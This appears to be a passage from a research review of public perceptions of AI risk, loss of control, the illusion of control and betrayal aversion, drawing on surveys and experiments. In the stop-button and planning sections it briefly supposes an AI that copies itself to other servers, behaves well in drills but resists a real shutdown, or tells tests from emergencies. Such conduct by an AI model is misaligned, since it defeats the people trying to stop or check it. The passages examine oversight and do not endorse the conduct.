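| In ten years, AI... | Expected: public | Expected: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Overall value: public | Overall value: experts |
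|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can no longer be controlled by humans" | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 | −46 | −51 |
| "destroys humanity" | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 | −43 | −81 |
| "is more intelligent than humans" | +18 | −6 | +49 | +16 | −22 | −4 |
| "is ahead of humans in its abilities" | +30 | +25 | +43 | +10 | −15 | +25 |
| "carries out medical diagnoses" | +47 | +79 | +21 | +5 | +16 | +61 |

Each participant rated only 15 statements, so each figure comes from roughly 230 members of the public or 25 experts. The experts' figures for any single statement are rough because so few of them rated it.

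To find out what drives the overall judgement, Brauner and colleagues used regression, a technique that estimates how much each of several factors contributes when the others stay the same. For the public, the average value of a statement came close to this formula:

value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

A 10-point rise in perceived benefit improved the overall judgement by about 7 points, while a 10-point rise in perceived risk lowered it by about 5. A statement's perceived likelihood had no significant effect. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in value between statements.

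Medical diagnosis has a risk of 20.9 and a benefit of 32.3. Risk lowers the predicted value by 10.5 points and benefit raises it by 22.9. The formula predicts a value of about +14, and the actual value was +16. AI that humans can no longer control has a risk of 57.2 and a benefit of −23.8, meaning people thought it useless. Risk lowers the predicted value by 28.8 points, and the negative benefit lowers it by another 16.9. The formula predicts −44, and the actual value was −46.

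Although benefit has the larger weight, risk contributes more to the public's dislike of losing control. The larger weight for benefit is an average over 71 statements, many of them about ordinary uses such as teaching students or flying planes, so it doesn't show that people care more about what AI can do for them than about its dangers.

In an interview for *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025), Brauner suggested that developers or policymakers who want people to accept AI might do better to emphasize its benefits than to reduce its risks, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. This may be good advice for a company selling diagnostic software, but it doesn't help with loss of control, which people see as having no benefits. People may also accept a system that nobody can control, which would not make it any safer.

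When participants in Brauner and colleagues' survey had to choose one priority for governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, while 13.0% chose transparency, the second most common answer. This fits Slovic's finding that people want strict regulation of hazards they see as uncontrollable. But Brauner and colleagues did not report whether the people who chose human control also rated loss of control as risky, so the survey doesn't test the link directly.

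### Liking AI and thinking it safe

People may judge a technology's risks and benefits from their general feeling about it, rather than weighing the two separately. This mental shortcut is called the affect heuristic. If they like the technology, they rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and if they dislike it, they do the reverse. Yet a technology can be both useful and dangerous, as a powerful medicine often is.

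The German results are consistent with this shortcut. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it (correlation of −0.64). The correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30). Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) also found that people who rated AI's social risk higher tended to rate its social value lower.

However, these correlations could arise in other ways. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may avoid calling something both useful and dangerous because they want their opinions to be consistent. Some people may also have good reasons to see high risk and little benefit, such as a translator who expects AI to take her job and ruin the quality of work in her field. The pattern also does not appear in every study. Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relationship between the perceived risks and benefits of the 30 activities and technologies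 they studied.

An experiment could separate these explanations. If people rely on a general feeling, telling them that AI is more useful than they thought should lower their estimate of its risk, even if they learn nothing new about the risk. The German and Italian surveys did not test this.

If the affect heuristic applies, it could distort judgements about loss of control in either direction. A programmer who enjoys her coding assistant may feel relaxed about far more powerful future systems, while a customer stuck with a bad chatbot may worry about them. Neither feeling is good evidence about whether people could shut down a superhuman system. The affect heuristic would also help explain why, in the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried more about one AI issue tended to worry more about all the others.

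### What the averages hide

A long-standing objection to the psychometric method is that researchers average people's ratings before looking for patterns. If half of a group rates the risk of loss of control at +100 and the other half rates it at 0, the average is +50, a rating nobody gave. Averaging can also produce a pattern across hazards that doesn't hold across people. The public may rate uncontrollable hazards as riskier on average, even if people who think AI is uncontrollable see no more risk in it than people who think it can be controlled.

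Brauner and colleagues analysed their data both ways. Across statements, they asked whether people judge riskier statements more negatively. Across people, they averaged each person's ratings and asked whether those who see more risk in AI generally have a more negative view of it. The weights were different:

| Comparison | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Benefit divided by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
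| Across people: public | −0.361 | +0.703 | 1.95 |
| Across people: experts | −0.195 | +0.623 | 3.19 |
| Across statements: public | −0.504 | +0.710 | 1.41 |
| Across statements: experts | −0.483 | +0.795 | 1.65 |

The researchers conclude that the public gives risk half the weight of benefit and experts give it only a third. That is true when comparing people, but when comparing statements, the experts marked down a risky possibility almost as much as the public did. The difference in weights therefore means that an expert's general sense of how risky AI is is a weaker guide to whether they like AI than it would be for a member of the public. It doesn't show that experts don't mind danger.

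The averages also make the results look tidier than individual opinions are. Among the public, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the differences between statements, but 82% of the differences between people. Among experts, they accounted for only 55% of the differences between people, so other factors must explain much of what separates an enthusiastic expert from a gloomy one.

Carbone and colleagues dealt with the objection by sorting their participants into four groups. The "Anxious & Uncertain" group, about a quarter of the sample, gave generative AI an average dread score of 4.95, compared with 4.10 for the "Concerned Bystanders". But the groups overlapped heavily. They scored 0.10 on a standard measure of separation, where 1 means the groups are completely distinct and 0 means people fall on the borders between them. The labels are therefore more useful for describing tendencies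 than for dividing people into four types.

### From current AI to superhuman AI

Superhuman AI would probably score high on both of Slovic's factors. Loss of control over it could be involuntary, catastrophic and fatal, and the technology is new and poorly understood. If Slovic's pattern holds, people should want the government to regulate it strictly. The AP-NORC poll fits this, but people can want the government to keep AI under human control without dreading a superhuman machine. The Italian study doesn't resolve this because it covered only software that generates content.

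The German statements suggest more directly that people object to losing control much more than to superior ability. The public gave AI that is "ahead of humans in its abilities" a mildly negative value of −15, and AI that humans can no longer control a value of −46. The gap was wider for the experts, from +25 to −51. Both groups apparently thought of superhuman ability and loss of control as separate, since someone who believes that the first would inevitably lead to the second would have little reason to welcome the first.

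These ratings are a poor measure of how bad people think the worst outcomes would be. The public rated AI that "destroys humanity" as less risky for them personally than AI that decides on hiring and promotions (+42 compared with +58). Many of them probably gave extinction a lower rating because they thought it unlikely, but that can't be the whole explanation, because expected likelihood and risk were barely related across all 71 statements. Participants also answered quickly, taking a median of under ten minutes for the whole survey, and some may have found it hard to apply "risk for you personally" to human extinction.

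The experts and the public disagreed most about whether loss of control will happen. In 2024, the public thought it somewhat likely within ten years and the experts thought it somewhat unlikely, but the experts judged the prospect at least as negatively. It would therefore be misleading to reassure people that experts, at least those in this group, are relaxed about losing control.

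## How well do people judge how much control they have?

In experiments, people tend to overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. Psychologists noticed the overestimates first, mostly in games of chance. For AI, the practical worry is that a safeguard could make people feel in control without making any system easier to stop.

### Lottery tickets and a flashing light

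In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) named people's tendency to overestimate their control. She defined the illusion of control as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify, and predicted that people would show it when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as choice or competition.

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven buyers chose their own card, and the experimenter handed cards to the other 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others (Clark and Wohl, 2021, *Langer's illusion of control and the cognitive model of disordered gambling*). In another of Langer's experiments, some participants learned their ticket's three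 numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. She then offered to exchange everyone's ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

In a 1979 study by the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, students chose on each turn whether to press a button, and afterwards estimated how much control it had given them over a light. As in the game with happy and sad faces, students whose button did nothing overestimated their control mainly when the light came on often. Students with symptoms of depression overestimated it less, though later researchers have disputed whether depressed people judge control more accurately.

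Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out other explanations for Langer's lottery result. A buyer who picked her favourite player may simply like the card, or may dread selling it and then watching it win. Neither reason requires her to think the card is more likely to win. Their 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, compared people who chose between equivalent options with people who got one at random. In one lottery, people rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale if they had chosen their numbers and 5.45 if the numbers were assigned. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 on their number.

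In a few of the experiments, choosers did rate their own option as more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues traced this to beliefs people held before choosing. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will pick it and rate it highly, but she would have rated it highly even if she hadn't chosen it. Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little. They add that real lottery players often pick family birthdays, so Langer may still have been right that people believe these games involve more than chance.

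Early success may also create a false sense of control. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, describes another 1975 experiment that Langer ran with Jane Roth. In a game of pure chance, people who won more at the start thought they were better at predicting the outcome. Other researchers found the same effect online in 2022, though it was smaller than they expected.

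### Why people err in both directions

Participants in these experiments usually had no control, so they could only err by overestimating it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also tested people who did have control. In one of their tasks, described by Collins (2016) in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They overestimated their control when clicking never worked or worked 15% of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. They were accurate only when clicking worked every time.

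These data warrant some caution. After allegations of data falsification in some of Gino's other papers, which she denies, her co-authors began to check their joint work. In Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Moore reported that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper and that he had never had the raw data. But he also reported that a new, preregistered run of the second of the paper's three studies gave largely the same results.

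Imperfect knowledge alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a person combines what she sees with what she expected beforehand:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior expectation

Here w is a number from 0 to 1 for how much she relies on the evidence. Say she expected to have 50% control, the evidence is right on average, and w is 0.6. If her true control is 15%, she estimates 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 50 = 29%, which is too high. If it is 85%, she estimates 71%, which is too low. She makes these errors even though she has no wish to feel powerful and is using poor information sensibly. The formula also allows for participants' accurate answers when clicking always worked. Every click changed the screen, which left little room for doubt, so they could rely almost entirely on what they saw.

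In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy also use imperfect information to explain why people are overconfident about some things and underconfident about others. Steiner (2018) formally models people who cannot avoid misperceptions but can influence which ones they have. In that model, the least harmful errors can include an illusion of control.

*Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020) reports an experiment in which people mistook coincidences for control. 48 adults made circular hand movements they couldn't see while watching a dot on a screen. On half the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of the trials where they didn't. They made most of their false claims when the replayed movement happened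 to resemble their own. A statistical model that used only this resemblance predicted how prone each person was to the illusion, and adding a general tendency to claim control did not improve the prediction.

If the same holds for AI, people may notice only part of a loss of control. With the figures above, a fall in true control from 85% to 15% would look like a fall from 71% to 29%. Participants in these experiments had many tries and saw the result each time. Nobody has that kind of practice at controlling superhuman AI, so w should be much lower. If w were 0.2, the same fall would look like one from 57% to 43%. This extrapolates from experiments with mouse clicks, and a dramatic incident could make people rely on the evidence much more. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the public, or the staff of an AI company, would notice the full size of a gradual loss.

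### Small changes to a forecast

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) found that people wanted some control over an algorithm but cared little about how much. Participants earned money by forecasting outcomes such as students' test scores. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts. In one experiment, it made little difference whether they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points or only 2. Relying on the model more also improved their forecasts, since it was more accurate than they were.

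These participants were not mistaken about their control, because a two-point adjustment really does change the forecast by two points. But if people accept an algorithm almost as readily when they can adjust it slightly as when they can adjust it a lot, a company could get people to accept its product by adding a setting that barely affects what the product does.

The tool in these experiments produced a single number, which participants saw before it counted. An AI agent may work for hours and take hundreds of actions before anyone checks its work. A manager who edits the last paragraph of its report has no influence on the emails it has already sent. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with such an agent to learn whether editing the report makes managers more willing to let it send the emails.

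### AI in government offices

Citizens usually cannot adjust the AI systems their government uses. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat this as a delegation problem, in which the public depends on an agent it cannot fully supervise. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three short descriptions of public services, one each on tax, welfare claims and bail (a court's decision on whether to release a defendant before trial).

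The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each description. In the "human" version, officials or judges did the work, often slowly or inconsistently. In the "benefits" version, AI did some or all of it faster and more consistently. The other three versions repeated the benefits and added a warning:

- **Dependency:** officials or judges have lost the expertise to check the AI or do without it.
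- **Contestability:** people can hardly challenge a decision, even a wrong one.
- **Assessability:** nobody outside the manufacturer can find out how the AI decides.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, both from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
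| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits + dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits + contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits + assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits alone raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. After any of the warnings, trust fell below the level for human officials, the feeling of lost control rose by more than a point, and between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the government to use less AI. The pattern was weaker for welfare, where the fall in perceived control after reading about the benefits alone was not statistically significant, and neither was the fall in trust after the dependency and contestability warnings.

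Oddly, people felt less in control when they read only about AI's benefits. In the tax description, the AI looked for empty fields and misplaced decimal points, and taxpayers never controlled how a clerk did that either. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI may feel alien. An earlier pilot with 301 other people points to another explanation. Compared with those who read about human officials, people who read about the benefits agreed more strongly that the government could no longer function effectively without AI (by 0.81 points), although the description never mentioned this. They may have worked out for themselves that an office that hands its routine work to a machine will find it hard to take back, in which case their answers were a reasonable guess about future control.

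The warnings were blunt, with the tax version of the dependency warning describing layoffs, errors that nobody had the expertise to trace and an authority "at the mercy of the AI system". Participants reported feeling a loss of control just after reading about one, so this part of the experiment does not show that they misjudged anything. The researchers expect a "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works and lose public trust as people come to understand the risks. This is plausible, but their survey described imaginary services and took most people under seven minutes. It did not follow anyone through years of dealing with a real service.

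### Locus of control and attitudes to AI

The evidence conflicts on whether people who feel in charge of their own lives, known as having an internal locus of control, view AI more or less favorably. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in an international sample of 543 people, those with a more internal locus of control had more positive attitudes to AI. In a survey of 1,150 American adults in the spring of 2021, however, people with a more internal locus were less comfortable with AI managing workplaces, from supermarkets to surgical teams. The effect was small. Locus of control, confidence with technology and openness to new things together explained only 5 to 7% of the differences in comfort, beyond what age, income and other background factors explained.

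The two results may be compatible. The American survey described AI as computers that carry out their own decisions, and asked about putting it in charge. A self-employed accountant who credits her success to her own work could welcome AI as a tool but object to putting it in charge. In the same survey, people who felt competent with technology were more comfortable with AI in charge, so general confidence and confidence with technology can be related to that comfort in opposite ways. The survey was also conducted before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used AI as a tool themselves.

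Neither correlation establishes causation. An internal outlook may shape people's opinion of AI, but working under software that sets their shifts could also convince them that they control very little. A third factor, such as income, could affect both. Higher earners were more comfortable with AI in the American survey, and money gives people more real control over their lives. In the international study, the link between locus of control and positive attitudes was partly mediated by what the researchers call AI pessimism aversion, an optimistic view of AI that neglects its dangers. People who feel in charge of their lives may extend that feeling to a technology they do not control, or they may like AI for other reasons and ignore its dangers because they like it. To separate these possibilities, researchers could measure the same workers' locus of control before and after some of their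 employers, chosen at random, introduce AI.

### When does a stop button give control?

Some slot machines have a "stopper" button that brakes the reels, but the machine fixes the result when they begin to spin. Clark and Wohl say that many gamblers still feel strongly that they caused the win. A stop button for AI could fail in the same way. It might shut a program down within a second, but after the program has copied itself to another company's servers.

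A useless control can still comfort people. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial they believed could reduce the gas panicked less, even though the dial did nothing. Those patients only needed to feel better, but a dangerous AI system would remain dangerous however people felt, and people who felt reassured might stop asking for a control that works.

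A shutdown button gives people control only to the extent that it reduces the chance of harm, which depends on several things going right. As an invented example, suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if nobody can stop it. The operators have a 50% chance of noticing the problem in time, an 80% chance of pressing the button if they notice, despite the cost of a shutdown, and a 90% chance of preventing the disaster if they press it. The button would then prevent 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of disasters and reduce the risk from 10% to 6.4%. If the operators had only a 5% chance of noticing in time, the risk would fall only to 9.6%. The button is the same in both cases, so a visitor to the control room would probably feel equally safe.

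Similarly, an official's signature gives control if she would refuse to sign when the AI is wrong, and if her refusal counts. In the tax version of the contestability warning, auditors had to sign every assessment, but after staff cuts they approved most of them without review, so they would not have refused to sign those that were wrong. Participants who read the contestability warnings felt a strong loss of control, so a signature does not reassure people who have heard that officials sign without review. Nobody read about the signature without the warning, so the experiment did not test whether such a signature would reassure people who don't know this.

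An agency can find out how much control its sign-off provides by planting errors in the AI decisions its officials review and counting how many they catch. An official with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each and may catch only 2% of the errors. She might catch most of them if she had fewer cases and could see the AI's reasons, but to have control she would also need the authority to reject a decision and colleagues who could still do the work by hand.

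Engineers can test a stop button by pressing it during a drill. The result is good evidence of whether the button will work in an emergency if the machine behaves the same way in both situations, but much weaker evidence if the machine can tell them apart.

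## What changes when the stronger party can choose and plan?

An AI might behave well in a drill and then resist a real shutdown, which a flood or an earthquake can't do. People might fear a capable agent more than an equally destructive force because the agent is harder to stop. Suppose a guard has left one of a warehouse's ten doors unlocked. A gust of wind that hits one door at random has a 10% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries every door will get in.

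People might also mind the same harm more when somebody chose to inflict it, even when the chance of harm is the same. Economists have measured this reaction in games with small sums of money at stake. Psychologists have changed what people believe about a robot or an AI, such as whether it can act on its own, and recorded how threatened they feel.

### Betrayal and bad luck

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, recruited 145 people in the Boston area. In their trust game, the first player could take a sure $10, which also gave the second player $10, or trust the second player, an anonymous stranger. According to Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), a trusted second player could split $30 evenly or keep $22 and leave the first player $8.

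A first player who refuses to trust may dislike risk in general, so Bohnet and Zeckhauser also ran two versions in which chance decided whether he got $15 or $8. In one, a second person received the matching $15 or $22 but made no decision. In the other, the first player played alone.

Each first player stated the lowest chance of getting $15 that he would accept in place of the sure $10. If the true chance was at least that high, he took the gamble, and otherwise he got the $10. In the trust game, the true chance was the share of second players who had chosen the even split. Naming a different number would not change the odds, so he had no reason to misstate his minimum.

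| Who decided the outcome | First players | Average minimum chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with no second person | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Chance, with a second person who received money | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The second person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A player who cared only about average winnings would name (10 − 8)/(15 − 8) = 0.29 in every version. The typical player in the chance games came close to this, while players who faced a person wanted much better odds for the same payoffs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to betrayal aversion, meaning that getting $8 because a stranger chose to keep $22 feels worse than getting $8 from an unlucky draw.

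Their formula for the minimum chance allows a rough estimate of how much worse:

minimum chance = (value of sure outcome − value of bad outcome) / (value of good outcome − value of bad outcome)

If a player values the sure outcome at $10 and the good outcome at $15, a minimum of 0.32 implies that the bad outcome felt like getting about $7.60, and a minimum of 0.54 implies that it felt like getting about $4.10. Betrayal would then have felt to the average player like losing about $3.50 on top of the money he lost.

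Betrayal aversion is different from expecting people to cheat. The players named the odds they would need, without guessing how many strangers were honest. (Only 9 of the 31 second players chose the even split, so a pessimistic guess would have been accurate.)

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later ran similar games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, reported in *Betrayal Aversion*. Again, people generally demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when chance did. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

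Betrayal may not explain the whole gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that people may respond differently when naming a minimum chance than when choosing between two options. Some players may have set the number as if they were bargaining for decent behaviour, even though it could not influence anyone. The evidence that people consider the other player's motives is stronger. In a 1998 experiment that Bohnet and Zeckhauser cite, willingness to trust also depended on how much the other player could gain by cheating.

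No AI took part in these games. If betrayal aversion extends to AI, people will accept less risk from an AI that might turn on them than from a machine that might break down, even when the chance and amount of harm are the same. But this requires them to see the AI as able to choose, which is not how they see a lottery machine.

### Robots that could ignore commands

Early experiments with robots tested whether machines seem more threatening when they appear able to choose. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

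Viewers of the "autonomous" robots found robots in general more threatening to jobs, resources and safety (which the researchers call realistic threats) and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain these reactions statistically, but realistic threats were often the stronger explanation.

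However, these robots were disobedient as well as independent, and the experiment can't show which trait bothered the viewers. Few people would object to a delivery robot that chooses its own route, but many would object if it refused to stop.

*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) tested a more personal situation, in which 125 participants met a virtual-reality character they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. These are correlations, so disliking the character from the start may have made some participants feel less in control. Both studies were also done before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable machine.

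### An assistant that could choose or feel

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two. They also overlap in people's minds, and participants in a pilot study associated free will with both.

In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems and summarises information. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, abandoned its calculations and read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient one felt nothing. All participants then read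 that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much autonomy and sentience Corion had, and how much of a mind, meaning both thinking and feeling. They also answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about whether AIs in general deserve moral consideration, whether AI may harm people (future generations, for example), and whether to ban advanced developments such as AI-enhanced humans.

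Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so Corion had autonomy, sentience, both or neither. Experiment 4 had about twice as many participants as Experiment 3 and left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the words themselves had affected people.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
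|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | higher | no clear change | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | higher | higher |
| 3 | 741 | higher | no clear change | no clear change | lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | higher | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time the researchers varied it, but the effect was small. It was about half a point on the seven-point scale in Experiment 1, and autonomy accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm in Experiment 4. Still, reading about a single assistant slightly changed participants' view of AI as a whole, even though the most objectionable thing the assistant did was study the weather.

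Describing an AI called Corion as sentient made AI seem more harmful only in Experiment 2. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that when people read that Corion could feel, they assumed it could also act on its own. Participants in that experiment rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy than the non-sentient one, although the description was about sentience. In Experiments 3 and 4, participants were also told whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. If so, people may fear a sentient machine mainly because they expect it to act on its own. But the researchers also note that Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, so the change in news coverage may have mattered too.

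Sentience raised Corion's mind rating by about 45 points in Experiment 2, compared with about 28 points for autonomy in Experiment 1. Sentience also had a larger average effect across all the outcomes in the four experiments (0.90 standard deviations compared with 0.70), but autonomy more reliably made people feel threatened. People can attribute a rich mind to an AI, and even believe that it deserves respect, without being more afraid of it.

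People who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans (the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.58), yet autonomy raised perceived harm without clearly raising support for bans. The small size of autonomy's effect may explain this. In Experiment 1, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.51, support for bans might rise by about 0.14 (0.28 × 0.51). The actual increase was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 254 participants. Experiment 4 is stronger evidence that autonomy has little effect on policy views, since it found almost no difference among 1,451 people. But the questions were about bans, and someone alarmed by an assistant that turns itself on might prefer a law requiring an off switch.

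Corion could choose, but it had no power to hurt anybody, so these experiments can't show whether people fear a dangerous agent more than an equally dangerous force. To test that, researchers could describe the same deadly blackout to three groups, with the same stated probability and number of deaths. One group would read that a storm might cause it, another that faulty software might, and the third that an AI might plan it. If people found the planned blackout worst, they would show something like betrayal aversion towards AI.

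### Does human-like language make people fear losing control?

Critics of AI journalism often object to saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because such wording may mislead readers about what the system is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes people's opinions. Between January and May 2026, the researchers surveyed 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science.

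Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest products and videos). The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions, one describing the AI in human-like terms and one in plain terms. According to the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read explicit warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

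Participants rated their agreement with three statements about losing control on a five-point scale before reading, and with three different statements afterwards. The first set was mild, for example that AI systems can influence people's opinions. The second was more alarming, for example that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI. Average agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept. The fall therefore doesn't show that the articles calmed people down, but its size can be compared between groups.

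| Text | Change in average agreement |
|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 |
| Warnings about AI | −0.14 |

Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the data for both technologies, the results on loss of control were about seven times more likely if human-like wording had no effect than if it had the kind of effect they were looking for. The combined data also favoured no effect on 11 of the 12 other outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm.

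The evidence is weaker for each technology separately. For recommendation systems, the data were about five times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. For language models, they were only about twice as likely, which Hou and colleagues count as inconclusive. These ratios depend on how large an effect one expects. When they repeated the analysis expecting effects half as large, the results for loss of control were inconclusive for both technologies. So a single reading session probably doesn't produce a large effect, but it could produce a small one, or an effect could build up over years of headlines.

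The warnings gave people a much less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers' test for loss of control was inconclusive, but it compared answers to the mild statements with answers to the alarming ones, which could have hidden any increase in fear. All five groups started at almost the same level of agreement, and agreement fell least among people who read the warnings. This suggests the warnings made people more worried about losing control, though comparing the groups directly would be a better test.

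The topic also seems to have mattered more than the wording. In both versions, agreement fell much less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. This fits the Corion experiments. Pauketat and colleagues changed what the AI could do, while Hou and colleagues changed only how the articles described it.

### AI as a colleague and AI as a boss

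People may accept an AI that makes its own choices in one role but not in another. Mays, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *AI as a boss?*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,254 Americans and found that comfort with AI as a peer and comfort with AI as a superior are separate dimensions. A general question about "comfort with AI" may therefore not measure what people think about taking orders from it.

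People's acceptance of AI in these roles was strongly associated with their locus of control, anxiety about communicating, fear of robots and confidence with technology. Women and older people were less comfortable. This survey also predates ChatGPT.

Americans now use AI much more, but they still seem reluctant to let it decide. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. In the survey, 72% had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). For each of the five decisions, 45% to 54% did not want AI involved at all.

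Doubts about AI's ability explain only part of this reluctance. Before participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment read anything, between 35% and 40% of those with an opinion expected AI to manage medical treatment at least as well as human doctors in 10 to 20 years. But in the groups about to read about language models, only about 11% wanted AI to manage their own treatment. Some of those who expected AI to do at least as well but didn't want it to manage their treatment may have thought it would only match doctors, which gave them no reason to switch.

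Some objections to AI have little to do with its ability or power. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* reports that Americans felt strong moral repugnance at automating about 12% of occupations, including funeral directors, athletes and artists. Athletes have no authority over anyone, so fear of being ruled by machines can't fully explain this repugnance.

### Who would accept decisions made by AI?

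In a 2026 Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults, 15% were willing to work for an AI boss, according to TechSpot. TechRadar's *More and more workers say they'd be happy with an AI boss* reports that about four in five preferred a human. The 15% figure alone doesn't support that headline's claim that acceptance is growing. Willingness to work for an AI boss is also weak evidence that anyone would accept a system nobody could overrule, because the worker can resign and the company can replace the software.

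People may prefer AI because they are dissatisfied with the humans it would replace. Someone who has waited eight months for a welfare decision may not much care whether a person or an AI makes the next one. This could explain why participants in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues trusted the government more after reading only about AI's benefits than after reading about slow or inconsistent officials.

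Betrayal aversion might also make some people favour AI. An employee betrayed by a manager who promoted his friends might prefer a program with no interests of its own, which could only make mistakes. She might accept it even if it made more mistakes than the manager, just as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players accepted worse odds from chance than from a person. She would probably change her mind if she learned that the program had goals of its own or that the manager could secretly adjust it. Her preference for the program doesn't show that she would welcome a superhuman AI that made its own plans.

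People can also see both the appeal and the danger. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on attitudes to AI and its military uses, respondents rated four statements about AI's benefits and four about its risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One benefit was that AI would help governments plan for the future and manage crises. One risk was that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decisions. Respondents leaned towards agreeing with both lists, with an average of 4.55 for the benefits and 5.30 for the risks, though these averages don't show how they rated these two statements.

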